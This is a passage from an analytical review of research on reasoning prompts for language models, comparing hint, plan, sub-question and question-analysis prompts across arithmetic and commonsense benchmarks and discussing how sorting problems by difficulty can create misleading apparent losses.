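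The choice of model seems to matter a great deal. *Hint-before-Solving Prompting* (Fu, Huangfu and colleagues, 2024) lists ChatGPT, probably the same GPT-3.5-turbo, at 79.1% on GSM8K and 55.1% on AQuA, both higher than Lei and Deng got with their hints. The set-ups differ, so this doesn't prove that the hints hurt, but they may have contributed nothing. Even the older model, text-davinci-002, could do much better on AddSub than 74.7%. It reached 83.3% in tests by Wei and colleagues, with examples that contained no reasoning.

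The scoring is a smaller concern. Lei and Deng used the model to check whether each of its replies matched the correct answer. When they tested this method on GSM8K replies they knew to be right or wrong, it misclassified 1.5% to 2% of them. Errors at that rate could move the AddSub score by a point or two, so they can't explain a gain of 12.6 points.

Lei and Deng's best-controlled comparison removed parts of the prompt on GSM8K. The full prompt scored 70.7%, compared with 69.2% without the sub-questions and 42.3% without the pseudocode. The sub-questions added at most a point or two, which could be chance, and nearly all of the benefit came from the pseudocode. Lei and Deng value the sub-questions mainly because they make the answer easier for people to follow. They did not repeat this comparison on AddSub, so we don't know whether sub-questions lowered accuracy there.

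Lei, Zhu and colleagues (2023) have kept revising their paper, and the October 2025 version has a new title, *Hint of Pseudo Code (HoPC)*. It describes three components: problem decomposition, reasoning in code-like language, and answer extraction. The new name fits the evidence better because the sub-questions contributed little. They also write that simple prompting is effective for single-step questions and that the difficulty lies in multi-step ones, which suggests that even they see little need for the method on a problem like the bottle caps.

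### Hints and plans compared on the same model

Fu and colleagues avoid the problem of mismatched models. In Hint-before-Solving, each worked example has a hint before its solution, so the model writes its own hint before solving the new problem. The hint can be a fact, an analysis of the question or a main idea for the solution. For a question about the second derivative of a function, for example, the hint might be that f''(x) denotes the second derivative.

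They added such hints to several existing prompts, including Plan-and-Solve, which Wang, Xu and colleagues introduced in 2023. Plan-and-Solve replaces "Let's think step by step" with "Let's first understand the problem and devise a plan to solve the problem", followed by an instruction to carry out the plan step by step. For the house problem, the plan might be to find the new value, then the total spent, then the difference. For the bottle caps problem, the plan is only to add two numbers, so stating it takes about as long as carrying it out.

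Fu and colleagues also tested Least-to-Most prompting, in which the model breaks a problem into simpler sub-problems and solves them in order. They used Mistral's Mixtral and three sizes of Meta's Llama 2, and rewrote the same worked examples to suit each prompt. The table gives the average change across the four models in percentage points. Lei and Deng's results are in the first row.

| Prompt | Compared with | AddSub or ASDiv | MultiArith | GSM8K |
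|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hint of Thought | Zero-shot CoT on an older model | +12.6 (AddSub) | not reported | +30.2 |
| Hint-before-Solving with CoT | CoT | +1.7 (ASDiv) | +1.5 | +3.1 |
| Plan-and-Solve | CoT | +3.1 (ASDiv) | +1.1 | +6.5 |
| Least-to-Most | CoT | −3.5 (ASDiv) | −28.9 | −7.1 |
| Hint-before-Solving with Plan-and-Solve | Plan-and-Solve | −0.6 (ASDiv) | −5.1 | −3.4 |

Adding a hint to an ordinary chain of thought (CoT) helped all four models on all three sets, though less on the easier problems. Plan-and-Solve also did better than CoT on average, again with its largest gain on GSM8K. It scored lower than CoT only on MultiArith with the 13-billion-parameter Llama, by 2.5 points.

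Hints had the opposite effect when the model was also writing a plan. On MultiArith, Mixtral's accuracy fell from 97.8% to 92.3%, a loss of about 33 of the 596 questions that Fu and colleagues used, which is far too many to be sampling error. This is the clearest case here of an added hint lowering accuracy on problems that a model nearly always solves. However, the harm was not specific to easy problems. Mixtral also lost 6.1 points on GSM8K, which is a larger share of its right answers (8.3%, against 5.6% on MultiArith).

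Fu and colleagues think an early hint interferes with planning. That is plausible, since a hint and a plan serve much the same purpose and may conflict. The limit of 500 tokens per reply could also have contributed, because a reply that contained a hint, a plan and a solution was more likely to be cut off before the answer.

The losses under Least-to-Most are much larger, and they don't follow difficulty either. Least-to-Most scored 22 to 42 points lower than CoT on MultiArith, 4 to 11 lower on GSM8K, and 1 to 5 lower on ASDiv. If splitting up a problem hurt more the easier the problem was, the loss should have been larger on ASDiv than on GSM8K. A loss of 42 points on two-step arithmetic looks more like a fault in how the examples were adapted than a general effect of sub-questions. Fu and colleagues say they aimed for a consistent set-up and did not try to reproduce earlier results.

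The quality of the hint seems to matter more than how easy the problem is. Fu and colleagues had the model write its hint in one run and its solution in the next. Two of the Llama models then scored 0.8 points lower than with CoT on MultiArith, or about five questions each, but 2.9 and 8.2 points higher on GSM8K. When GPT-4 wrote the hints, every model improved on every set. Mixtral reached 99.2% on MultiArith, compared with 96.1% for CoT without hints. A good hint can therefore help even when scores are already near the maximum, although some of the benefit may come from GPT-4 solving part of the problem in the hint.

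### Other differences between the benchmarks

MultiArith and AddSub differ in more than the number of steps, so we can't tell from their scores which difference is responsible. The most obvious complication is that a model has less room to improve on an easy benchmark. PaLM 540B gained 39 points from chain of thought on GSM8K and 5.8 on SingleEq, but it had far more errors to correct on GSM8K. Chain of thought reduced its errors by 48% on GSM8K and 43% on SingleEq, so by this measure it was almost as useful on the easy set. But this ceiling doesn't fully explain why chain of thought reduced the same model's errors by 91% on MultiArith and increased them by a third on AddSub.

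The wording of the prompt may also suit one benchmark better than another. Kojima and colleagues compared their opening sentences only on MultiArith. Shortening the best one to "Let's think" lowered accuracy from 78.7% to 57.5%, while "Let's solve this problem by splitting it into steps" gave 72.2%. Because they did not test which wording works best on AddSub, a loss of 2.6 points there with one sentence is weak evidence about step-by-step prompts in general.

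Answer format can matter even more. StrategyQA is a set of yes-or-no questions that need several facts, such as whether a September 11th memorial would include firefighters. With direct prompting, text-davinci-002 scored 12.7% with the phrase that specified the format and 54.3% with "The answer is". With reasoning, it scored 54.8% and 52.3%, respectively. Reasoning therefore appears to add 42 points with the format phrase but lose 2 with the plain phrase. Because 12.7% is far below what guessing would score on yes-or-no questions, most of those failures must have come from the form of the replies.

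Multiple-choice questions have a related problem, because more than one option can be defensible. On CommonsenseQA, a set of everyday questions, reasoning lowered accuracy by 4.2 or 8.6 points, depending on the prompt phrase. One question was where a well-used toy car is likely to be. When asked directly, the model chose "child's room", the expected answer. When told to think step by step, it again began with the child's room, but then added that a child's room is likely to be in a house and chose "house". This counts as harmful overthinking under the answer key, although "house" is also a defensible answer.

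Finally, the model may have been trained on the easier questions. Kojima and colleagues note that text-davinci-002's training data extended to June 2021. AddSub dates from 2014 and MultiArith from 2015, while GSM8K came out in October 2021, after that cutoff. If the model had memorised an AddSub answer, direct prompting could retrieve it, and reasoning could only introduce errors. The loss would then come from replacing recall with calculation, and it would not appear on new problems of the same difficulty.

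*Reasoning or Reciting?* (Wu, Qiu and colleagues, 2023) tests models on familiar tasks and on altered versions of them, such as addition in base 9 instead of base 10. Zero-shot CoT lowered the accuracy of Google's PaLM-2 on addition, and Wu, Qiu and colleagues suggest overthinking and memorisation as possible explanations. Either would explain a loss on familiar sums, but memorisation would not explain a loss on sums that the model has never seen.

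Memorisation can't fully explain the results on the older benchmarks. MultiArith is almost as old as AddSub, but text-davinci-002 answered only 17.7% of it correctly when asked directly. If the model had memorised the answers, it should have done much better. Its 72.2% on AddSub could come from memory, from the ability to do a single addition or subtraction without writing out steps, or from both.

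## Sorting the problems of one benchmark by difficulty

Researchers can sort one benchmark's questions into easy and hard groups and compare prompts on each group, which avoids some of the differences between benchmarks. The overall score can hide a large difference between two prompts on hard questions, because it depends on how many questions of each kind the benchmark contains. *Your Benchmark Is an Empirical Measure Over Difficulty* (2026) makes the same point about models, which can look nearly tied on a benchmark full of easy questions even when one is much better at hard ones.

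The results depend heavily on how the questions are sorted. If a question counts as easy because the model got it right once, almost any other prompt will seem to hurt accuracy on the easy questions.

### Question-Analysis Prompting

In *Question-Analysis Prompting Improves LLM Performance in Reasoning Tasks*, Yugeswardeenoo, Zhu and O'Brien (2024) proposed a prompt that makes the model restate a problem before solving it. The prompt begins "Explain this problem to me in at least n words" and then asks for the answer. They set n to 25, 50, 100, 150 or 200. With n = 150, a model would have to write at least 150 words about the bottle caps before adding 7 and 7. Without a minimum word count, the model mostly skipped the explanation and started solving.

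They tested GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 Turbo on GSM8K, AQuA, StrategyQA and 220 mathematics questions from the SAT, a US college admissions test. The table gives accuracy in percent, with GPT-3.5 first and GPT-4 second. The chain-of-thought prompt contained eight worked examples.

| Prompt | GSM8K | AQuA | SAT | StrategyQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No instruction | 78.7 / 95.3 | 52.8 / 78.7 | 70.9 / 96.8 | 65.1 / 76.3 |
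| n = 25 | 67.1 / 94.8 | 39.4 / 77.6 | 35.0 / 94.5 | 63.1 / 77.6 |
| n = 50 | 77.8 / 93.4 | 50.0 / 79.1 | 52.7 / 95.9 | 61.4 / 76.9 |
| n = 100 | 77.4 / 94.6 | 53.9 / 75.6 | 75.0 / 96.8 | 57.1 / 77.2 |
| n = 150 | 78.5 / 94.7 | 59.4 / 78.0 | 78.6 / 97.3 | 53.2 / 77.6 |
| n = 200 | 76.8 / 95.0 | 52.4 / 76.4 | 75.0 / 98.2 | 51.8 / 75.9 |
| Chain of thought | 79.0 / 95.6 | 53.1 / 74.4 | 65.9 / 95.0 | 59.2 / 75.1 |

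With n = 150, GPT-3.5 answered about 17 more questions correctly on both AQuA and the SAT, but no more on GSM8K. GPT-4's accuracy on the three arithmetic sets changed by less than a point. GPT-3.5's gains may also be somewhat overstated, since 150 was the best of the five lengths tested on both sets. *From Canonical to Complex* (2025) tried 17 prompts three times each on undergraduate thermodynamics questions, and a similar "analyze then answer" prompt gave GPT-4o no statistically significant gain.

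The model probably reasons a good deal even in the baseline, where it gets a question with no instruction. Ariel, Hadad and colleagues (2026) found in *Spontaneous reasoning reorders language models' gains from chain-of-thought* that open-weight models answered practically every GSM8K question at length when the prompt did not mention showing any working. GPT-3.5's 78.7% on GSM8K suggests that it did the same. The experiment therefore tests what an explanation adds to a model's ordinary reasoning, and gives little evidence about whether the model should reason at all.

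The shortest explanation (n = 25) did worst on arithmetic, but at that setting GPT-3.5 left 51% of its SAT answers and 19% of its AQuA answers unfinished. In one case it explained that a formula gave the monthly payment on a loan, said that it had to find the loan amount, and stopped. If none of the unfinished SAT answers counted as correct, GPT-3.5 was right on about 71% of those it finished, almost the same as its accuracy with no instruction. So the drop to 35.0% on the SAT is very weak evidence about the quality of short reasoning.

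### The easy and hard groups

Yugeswardeenoo and colleagues call a question easy if the model answers it correctly with no instruction, and hard if it doesn't. The arithmetic columns below combine GSM8K, AQuA and the SAT, and the commonsense columns cover StrategyQA. The last prompt is "Take a deep breath and work on this problem step-by-step".

| Prompt | Arithmetic, easy | Arithmetic, hard | Commonsense, easy | Commonsense, hard | Average words, easy arithmetic |
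|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| n = 25 | 84.7 | 30.1 | 89.5 | 24.3 | 95 |
| n = 50 | 90.0 | 36.7 | 87.7 | 24.6 | 124 |
| n = 100 | 91.5 | 39.5 | 83.8 | 26.9 | 200 |
| n = 150 | 92.3 | 43.2 | 81.4 | 27.0 | 224 |
| n = 200 | 91.1 | 41.3 | 80.0 | 25.0 | 270 |
| Chain of thought | 92.6 | 35.0 | 85.8 | 27.3 | 99 |
| Deep breath | 93.6 | 34.9 | 91.3 | 20.3 | 146 |

On easy arithmetic, the 150-word explanation scored 0.3 points below chain of thought, although its replies were more than twice as long. On hard arithmetic, it scored 8.2 points higher. The percentages are consistent with pooling both models' answers, with about 3,000 easy cases and 590 hard ones. The explanation would then have produced about 9 fewer right answers on the easy cases and 48 more on the hard ones. But about four-fifths of the hard cases come from GPT-3.5, so the difference between easy and hard cases may partly reflect a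 difference between the models.

The losses on commonsense questions are larger. Accuracy on the easy ones fell from 89.5% with n = 25 to 80.0% with n = 200. The overall scores suggest that nearly all of this drop came from GPT-3.5. Its accuracy on StrategyQA fell from 65.1% with no instruction to 51.8% with n = 200, barely better than guessing on yes-or-no questions, while GPT-4's fell by only 0.4 points.

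Yugeswardeenoo and colleagues blame over-explanation, and they give one arithmetic and one commonsense example. In the arithmetic problem, a gecko eats 70 crickets in three days: 30% of them on the first day, 6 fewer on the second, and the rest on the third. The task is to find how many it eats on the third day. With n = 200, the model correctly worked out 21, 15 and 34, but then added them "as a final answer" and replied 70. With n = 50, it answered 34, which is correct. The commonsense question was whether a geographer would use biochemistry. With n = 25, the model said no, which matches the answer key. With n = 50, it described a geographer testing polluted soil and answered "True" instead.

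The gecko reply is a clear case of harmful overthinking, but such cases do not seem to dominate the arithmetic results. Accuracy on easy arithmetic rose as n increased from 25 to 150 and fell by only 1.2 points at 200. The deep-breath prompt also produced longer replies than chain of thought and did slightly better on the easy questions.

### A loss created by the sorting

By construction, the baseline scores 100% on the easy group and 0% on the hard one. No other prompt can score higher on the easy group or lower on the hard one. A prompt that has the same overall accuracy as the baseline will therefore appear to hurt on easy questions and help on hard ones, unless it gets exactly the same questions right.

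Suppose a benchmark has 600 problems that a model solves 95% of the time and 400 that it solves 40% of the time. On average, one run with the baseline prompt gives these results:

| Type of problem | Baseline right ("easy") | Baseline wrong ("hard") |
|---|---|---|
| 600 problems at 95% | 570 | 30 |
| 400 problems at 40% | 160 | 240 |
| Total | 730 | 270 |

The "easy" group now includes 160 problems that the model usually gets wrong, and the "hard" group includes 30 that it nearly always gets right. Suppose a second prompt has the same chance of success as the baseline on each problem, and its errors are independent of the baseline's. On the "easy" group it gets 0.95 × 570 + 0.40 × 160 = 605.5 right, or 83%. On the "hard" group it gets 0.95 × 30 + 0.40 × 240 = 124.5 right, or 46%.

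The second prompt appears to spoil 17% of the baseline's right answers and fix 46% of its wrong ones, but it gets 730 problems right in total, the same number as the baseline. This effect is called regression to the mean, in which a group chosen for an unusually good result tends to do worse the next time.

The accuracies that Yugeswardeenoo and colleagues report can be read as the harm and repair rates defined earlier. A score of 92.3% on easy arithmetic is a harm rate of 7.7%, and a score of 43.2% on hard arithmetic is a repair rate of 43.2%. These rates measure how many answers changed, but not how many changed because of the explanation, since some would have changed if the model had just tried again.

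Yugeswardeenoo and colleagues set the temperature, which controls how randomly a model picks its words, to zero, but this doesn't remove the problem. A new prompt can still change the model's answer when no answer is much more likely than the others, and even the same prompt doesn't always give the same result. In *Phantom Gains*, Xu, Yan and colleagues (2026) ran a Qwen3 model twice on 200 competition problems at temperature zero, with no changes between runs. Nine right answers became wrong and six wrong answers became right. Most such changes came from the way a server processes many requests at once. In another pair of tests, 16 of 200 results changed when the server processed 64 requests together, and 4 changed when it processed them one at a time.

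### Comparing two prompts within a group

Comparing two prompts that both differ from the baseline removes much of the bias. In the worked example, a third prompt of the same quality would also score about 83% and 46% in the two groups, tying with the second prompt. The 0.3-point gap between the 150-word explanation and chain of thought is therefore better evidence about easy arithmetic than the 7.7% harm rate.

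The bias cancels only if both prompts resemble the baseline equally. Suppose a prompt reproduces the baseline's answers on a random half of the problems and answers the rest independently. In the worked example, its overall accuracy would still be 73%, but it would score about 91% on the "easy" group and 23% on the "hard" one. It would therefore seem much safer on easy problems and much less useful on hard ones.

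The deep-breath prompt may be an example. It beat the 150-word explanation by 1.3 points on easy arithmetic and lost to it by 8.3 points on hard arithmetic, but overall it got about 3,011 answers right, compared with 3,020 for the explanation. Perhaps short replies suit easy questions. But a mild instruction to work step by step may change the model's usual reply less than a demand for 150 words does, and that difference alone could produce the pattern.

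The commonsense losses are harder to explain this way. From n = 25 to n = 200, accuracy fell by 9.5 points on the easy group and rose by 0.7 points on the hard group. If the longer explanations had only made the replies less like the baseline's, accuracy on the hard group should have risen by about 23 points to compensate. The overall scores, which involve no sorting, fell too, so the long explanations probably made GPT-3.5 worse at these questions.

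### Sorting with repeated runs

A researcher can largely avoid the bias by running the baseline many times and sorting the problems by how often it succeeds. In the worked example, if a problem counts as easy when the baseline solves it in at least 14 of 20 runs, only about 3 of the 1,000 problems would end up in the wrong group on average. The researcher then has to test every prompt, including the baseline, on new runs. Both prompts would score about 95% on the easy group and 40% on the hard one, which are their true success rates.

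Xu and colleagues ran each problem 128 times to study what models lose during training. They counted a problem as newly solved only if its success rate reached 59%, and as newly lost only if it fell below 41%, so small changes around 50% did not count. When they judged an untrained model by single runs, 18.9% of 1,163 problems near that boundary appeared to switch between solved and unsolved. With the repeated runs, 0.8% did.

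Using new runs for the comparison matters as much as using many runs. Zhang, Koyejo and Yang (2026), in *The Illusion of Robustness*, put thousands of meaningless invented words before each question. GPT-5.4's accuracy on MMLU-Pro, a test covering many subjects, fell by only 2.1 points overall, but by 26.2 points on the worst-affected tenth of the questions, even after a correction for chance. The correlation between a model's existing uncertainty on a question and the change in its answers was strong when they measured both on the same runs. It dropped to 0.21 with separate runs, so much of the apparent link came from noise shared by the two measurements.

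Sorting by repeated runs can also show whether a model adjusts its reasoning to a problem's difficulty. *Learning When to Think* (2025) divided MATH-500, a set of 500 MATH problems, into eight levels according to a reasoning model's accuracy over 16 runs. When a special prompt led the model to skip its reasoning on some problems, it did so about as often on hard problems as on easy ones. Making reasoning optional therefore doesn't guarantee that a model will use it mainly on the problems that need it.

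### Sorting by the number of steps

Another solution is to measure difficulty without using the model's answers, for example by counting the steps in a problem's standard solution. Zhou, Schärli and colleagues used the number of steps in *Least-to-Most Prompting Enables Complex Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2022) to test their method of working through sub-questions.

Least-to-most prompting has two stages. In the first, the model reads examples of how to split problems up, then lists sub-questions for the new problem. For the house problem, it might ask what the house is worth now and how much Josh spent. In the second, the model answers the sub-questions one at a time, and the original question comes last. Each new prompt includes the earlier sub-questions and their answers, so when the model has to find the profit, its prompt already contains the figures $200,000 and $130,000.

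On GSM8K, Zhou and colleagues merged the two stages of least-to-most prompting into one reply and gave the model a single worked example. In the example, Elsa has 5 apples, Anna has 2 more than Elsa, and the question is how many they have together. The least-to-most prompt first lists two sub-questions, how many apples Anna has and how many they have together, and then answers them. The chain-of-thought prompt contains the same solution without the list. They tested both prompts on Codex. The counts below are calculated from the published percentages.

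| Steps in solution | Questions | Right with chain of thought | Right with least-to-most | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 326 | 250 (76.7%) | 243 (74.5%) | −7 |
| 3 | 370 | 249 (67.3%) | 255 (68.9%) | +6 |
| 4 | 298 | 177 (59.4%) | 178 (59.7%) | +1 |
| 5 or more | 325 | 127 (39.1%) | 147 (45.2%) | +20 |

We would expect this pattern if sub-questions help on long problems and hurt on short ones. Regression to the mean can't have produced it, because the grouping didn't depend on the model's answers. However, the loss on two-step problems is only 7 questions out of 326, well within the margin of error. Even the gain of 20 on the longest problems is somewhat uncertain if we treat the two scores as independent.

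The two-step problems were not easy for Codex either, since it got almost a quarter of them wrong with chain of thought. The harm-and-repair formula is one possible explanation for the pattern. If least-to-most prompting made about 7% of right answers wrong and corrected about 15% of wrong ones at every problem length, the changes would be within two percentage points of those in the table. This explanation doesn't require the list of sub-questions to be more confusing on a short problem than on a long one.

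The worked example could also explain some of the gain. It has two steps, so every longer problem required more steps than the model had been shown. When Zhou and colleagues wrote better prompts with several examples from GSM8K's training questions, chain of thought scored 68.6% overall and least-to-most 68.0%. The sub-questions may therefore have helped mainly by showing the model how to extend a short example.

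Results on a simpler task support this. Given a list of words, the model has to join their last letters, so that "think, machine" becomes "ke". The examples in the prompt contained two or three words. On lists of 4 words, least-to-most scored 94.0% and chain of thought 84.2%. On lists of 12 words, the scores were 74.0% and 31.8%. Sub-questions helped more on longer lists and did not hurt on the shortest ones, though even those were longer than the examples.

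Sub-questions show little advantage on ordinary benchmarks in later results. Liu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Role of Prompting Strategies in LLM Test-Time Scaling*, sampled many answers to each question and called it easy for a given prompt if the correct answer was the single most common one, and so would win a majority vote. Across six benchmarks, 88.1% of questions were easy for a Qwen2.5 model with chain of thought and 87.4% with least-to-most. For GPT-4o-mini, both figures were 89.8%. This definition can differ from the ordinary meaning of "easy". A question that the model gets right 30% of the time is easy if no wrong answer is as common, while one that it gets right 40% of the time is hard if a particular wrong answer comes up 50% of the time.

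Step counts are also a rough measure. *Exploring LLM Reasoning Through Controlled Prompt Variations* (2025) counts the sentences in GSM8K's standard solutions, but notes that problems with the same count can still differ in difficulty. Changing one part of a problem and keeping the rest the same gives more control. *A Four-Stage Decomposition of Word-Problem Solving and Mechanistic Fragility* (2026) compares variants of GSM8K problems with a harder set called GSM-P1. On the harder set, accuracy fell from 24.1% to 6.8% with direct prompting, but only from 95.0% to 91.2% with chain of thought. Adding text without adding difficulty lowered accuracy by 0.4 points with direct prompting and 1.6 points with chain of thought, so longer questions alone can't account for most of the drop. Chain of thought raised accuracy by 84.4 points on the harder set and 70.9 points on the easier one.

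### Difficulty levels set in advance

In *Rethinking Decomposition*, Liao, Gill and colleagues (2026) ran one of the most direct recent tests of sub-questions. They gave a model 100 questions about a US government database of bridges and had it turn each one into SQL, the language for querying databases. The questions were grouped into five levels of 20 by the kind of SQL they required. In the direct condition, the model wrote one query per question. In the "forced" condition, it split most questions into sub-questions, wrote a query for each, and combined the queries.

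On the three easiest levels, scores were between 85% and 100% under every condition, with no clear loss from sub-questions. Differences were larger on harder questions. At the hardest level, GPT-4o got 16 of 20 right when answering directly and 14 with sub-questions, while the smaller GPT-4.1 mini went from 12 to 13. Each level has only 20 questions, so one answer changes its score by 5 percentage points.

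Liao and colleagues also report the changes question by question, which most of the older studies do not. Sub-questions changed 6 of GPT-4.1 mini's 86 right answers to wrong ones and 5 of its 14 wrong answers to right ones. Accuracy fell by one percentage point, with a 95% confidence interval from a loss of 7.5 points to a gain of 5.5. A third condition let the model choose when to use sub-questions, and GPT-4.1 mini used them on only 10 questions, all at the second-hardest level. It still answered one fewer question correctly at the hardest level, but sub-questions can't have caused that because it used none there.

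Scoring also affected how much forced sub-questions appeared to hurt the full-size GPT-4.1. Its score fell from 83% to 76% when its results had to match the expected column names, but only from 89% to 87% when the scoring ignored column names and allowed slightly more rounding. Much of the apparent damage therefore came from the form of the output.

Two other studies also give little support to the idea that extra material mainly hurts on easy questions. *The Structural Attention Tax* (2026) added facts from a knowledge graph, a database of linked facts, to the prompt. When it sorted questions by their own features, the harm fell mostly on the most complex group, though each group had only about 65 questions. *Thinking to Recall* (2026) used the labels in a factual quiz, SimpleQA-Verified, to separate simple questions from those that need reasoning or several steps. The labels poorly predicted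 how much reasoning helped, apparently because reasoning mostly helped models remember facts. The quiz has few complex questions, so this result is uncertain too.

In the database experiment, human reviewers judged 96.9% of 258 sub-questions valid. Some errors came instead from combining the answers. One question asked for the 15 states with the most bridges, along with each state's national rank by average bridge age and by total deck area. The model identified the right parts, but it selected the 15 states first and then ranked them only against each other.

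## Varying the number of hints and sub-questions

When one prompt asks for sub-questions and another doesn't, the whole method differs between them. A few experiments keep the method fixed and vary only how many rounds of sub-questions a model may ask, how much of a solution it reads, or how many steps its worked examples contain. In some clear cases, an extra hint turned a right answer into a wrong one. The experiments also suggest that the truth and relevance of the hints matter more than their number.

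### The Socratic Questioning algorithm

In Socratic Questioning, the number of sub-questions depends on how confident the model is. Qi, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *The Art of SOCRATIC QUESTIONING*, tested it mainly on ChatGPT. It works like this:

1. The model answers the question, using any hints it already has, and rates its confidence as high, middle or low.
2. If the rating is high, the algorithm accepts the answer.
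3. If not, the model writes a few simpler sub-questions.
4. The algorithm goes through the same steps for each sub-question, which can lead to further sub-questions.
5. The model rewrites each sub-question and its answer as one statement, such as "Oranges grow in California". These statements become hints.
6. The model tries the original question again with the new hints.

Qi and colleagues call each attempt at a question a turn and the number of levels of sub-questions the depth. The algorithm limits both the number of turns and the depth. When it reaches either limit, it accepts the model's next answer regardless of the model's confidence.

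In one of their examples, a ball slides down a frictionless slope of height h, and the model has to find its speed at the bottom. The model first responded that it did not know. It then generated three questions as hints: whether energy is conserved (yes), what the ball's energy is at the top (mgh), and what it is at the bottom (½mv²). With these hints, it set the two energies equal and got the right answer, v = √(2gh). With an ordinary chain of thought, the model included friction, although the question excluded it.

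Whether the model continues depends entirely on its confidence rating. Qi and colleagues used five worked examples in the prompt to teach the model to rate itself. By their description, a right answer supported by hints is rated "high", a right answer without such hints "middle", and a wrong answer "low". A model that followed these examples would never rate its first attempt "high", because it has no hints yet, so even the bottle cap problem would lead to sub-questions.

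Qi and colleagues say ChatGPT tended to be overconfident and so asked sub-questions infrequently. It still needed an average of 9.2 model calls per question with a maximum of two turns, and 18.7 with a maximum of three. A question that it answered confidently at once would have needed only one call, so it must have continued past its first attempt on many questions.

### Two turns or three

Qi and colleagues compared the two limits on four tests: MATH, the physics and chemistry parts of MMLU (a multi-subject exam), and LogiQA (a set of logic questions). The table gives the number of correct answers, calculated from the published percentages.

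| Test | Questions | Chain of thought | Two turns | Three turns | Change with third turn |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 300 | 22 (7.33%) | 23 (7.67%) | 35 (11.67%) | +12 |
| Physics | 235 | 159 (67.66%) | 168 (71.49%) | 163 (69.36%) | −5 |
| Chemistry | 203 | 116 (57.14%) | 129 (63.55%) | 129 (63.55%) | 0 |
| LogiQA | 300 | 145 (48.33%) | 178 (59.33%) | 174 (58.00%) | −4 |

The third turn helped ChatGPT on the test it found hardest and hurt it slightly on physics, which it found easiest. Qi and colleagues suggest that two turns are enough for most physics and logic questions. That would explain why a third turn didn't help on physics, but not why it made the results slightly worse.

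The losses are small enough that chance could explain them. In physics, the most one-sided split that the totals allow is five right answers spoiled by the third turn and no wrong ones corrected. If spoiling and correcting were equally likely, a split that one-sided would still occur about one time in 16. Any other split would be weaker evidence of harm, and the loss of four on LogiQA is weaker still.

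The gain of 12 correct answers on MATH is harder to judge. It is unlikely to be chance if the third turn corrected 12 answers and spoiled none, but it could be if the turn corrected 30 and spoiled 18. Across all four tests, the third turn raised the number of correct answers from 498 to 501 out of 1,038 and used about twice as many calls to the model.

A second experiment gives more reason to doubt the MATH result. Qi and colleagues varied both limits on MATH and published the scores as a grid. The rows below are ordered to match their statement that accuracy falls as the maximum depth rises.

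| Maximum depth | Two turns | Three turns | Four turns |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 30 (10.00%) | 35 (11.67%) | 33 (11.00%) |
| 3 | 28 (9.33%) | 30 (10.00%) | 37 (12.33%) |
| 4 | 24 (8.00%) | 24 (8.00%) | 35 (11.67%) |

The 35 right answers with three turns match the grid's score at depth 2, but the 23 with two turns is below the grid's lowest score, 24. In the grid, the third turn adds only 5 right answers at depth 2, then 2 at depth 3 and 0 at depth 4.

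Qi and colleagues conclude that performance improves with more turns and declines with more depth. The average score in the grid rises from 27 correct answers out of 300 with two turns to 35 with four, which fits the claim about turns fairly well. The claim about depth holds with two or three turns but not with four, where the shallowest setting did worst. All nine scores lie between 24 and 37, so chance could explain much of the pattern.

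On the questions that went to a third turn, Socratic Questioning beat the other prompts on MATH but did worse than them on physics. The physics result is weak evidence that long questioning hurts on easier material, because selecting these questions favours the other prompts. A physics question can reach a third turn because the first round of sub-questions happened to produce poor hints, which don't affect a chain of thought on the same question.

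Questions the model answered correctly had 3.28 hints on average, and those it answered incorrectly had 3.68. Qi and colleagues explain the difference by suggesting that the model requested more hints when it couldn't answer a question, but the extra hints could also have caused errors.

Sub-questions did no overall harm on easier arithmetic. On GSM8K, Socratic Questioning scored 89.33%, against 79.0% for a single chain of thought and 86.0% for a majority vote among 20 chains. These percentages fit a sample of 300 questions, which would mean 268, 237 and 258 correct answers. The 31-question lead over a single chain is too large to be chance, but the 10-question lead over the vote could be chance. Qi and colleagues do not compare different numbers of turns on GSM8K, so we don't know whether fewer sub-questions would have done as well.

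### How extra hints lead to wrong answers

The appendix to the same paper shows how an additional turn can go wrong. The question is whether sound travels slightly faster on a cold day, a hot day, a day with steady temperature or none of these. After one round of sub-questions, the model had two hints:

- The speed of sound increases with temperature.
- Humidity is a factor in the speed of sound.

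The first hint settles the question, and the model chose the hot day, which is correct. With a limit of two turns, the algorithm stops there. But the model rated its confidence as "middle", so with a limit of three it asked more sub-questions and got three more hints:

- Temperature, humidity and the density of the medium can all affect the speed of sound.
- The speed depends on the density and elasticity of the medium.
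- The speed increases with humidity because humid air is denser.

The model then changed its answer to "none of these". This is a clear case of harmful overthinking.

Most of the new hints are true but irrelevant, because the question mentions only temperature. They may have made the question seem to depend on too many things to have a simple answer. The last hint is also partly false. Sound does travel slightly faster in humid air, but humid air is less dense than dry air. Asking for more hints increases the chance that at least one is bad. If each hint independently had a 90% chance of being true and relevant, two hints would both be good 81% of the time, and five would all be good only 59% of the time.

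The confidence rating was also part of the problem. Qi and colleagues call this a calibration error, meaning that the model's confidence did not match its chance of being right. Under their labelling scheme, a right answer with a supporting hint should have counted as "high". The two-turn version got the question right only because it had no turns left. They say ChatGPT was also prone to the opposite error, high confidence in a wrong answer, which would make the algorithm stop too early.

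Another physics example shows what can happen at greater depth. The question is what happens to the angular momentum of a spinning system that contracts and spins faster, with no external torque (twisting force). The angular momentum stays the same. It is the rotational speed multiplied by the moment of inertia, which measures how far the mass lies from the axis. If contraction halves the moment of inertia, the speed doubles and the product does not change.

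The model generated a sub-question about what affects the rotational speed of a spinning system and answered "conservation of angular momentum", which was enough to solve the problem. With a larger depth limit, it generated a further sub-question about how rotational speed and angular momentum are related, and answered that they are directly proportional. This is true of an object that keeps its shape but false of one that contracts. The model replaced its earlier answer with this rule and concluded that the angular momentum increases.

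The deeper sub-question left out the key condition that the system was contracting, even though Qi and colleagues' prompt told the model to write self-contained questions and to copy context from the original where necessary. Each further level makes such an omission more likely, because the model writes a sub-question about a sub-question instead of about the original problem.

Qi and colleagues chose both examples to illustrate these failures and do not say how often each failure occurred. Both examples fit the theory that every added step is another chance for a mistake, but the particular statements in those steps did more damage than the number of steps.

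### True, false and irrelevant hints

In Socratic Questioning, the model writes all the hints, so the effect of more hints can't be separated from the effect of worse ones. Agrawal, Singla and colleagues (2024), in *Give me a hint*, kept the number of hints at one and varied the quality. They tested 11 models on 100 MATH problems from each of seven topics. Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash wrote the helpful hints after seeing the problem and its correct answer. The other hints were either deliberately misleading or taken from a different problem. The table gives accuracy in percent.

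| Models | No hint | Helpful hint | Misleading hint | Hint for another problem |
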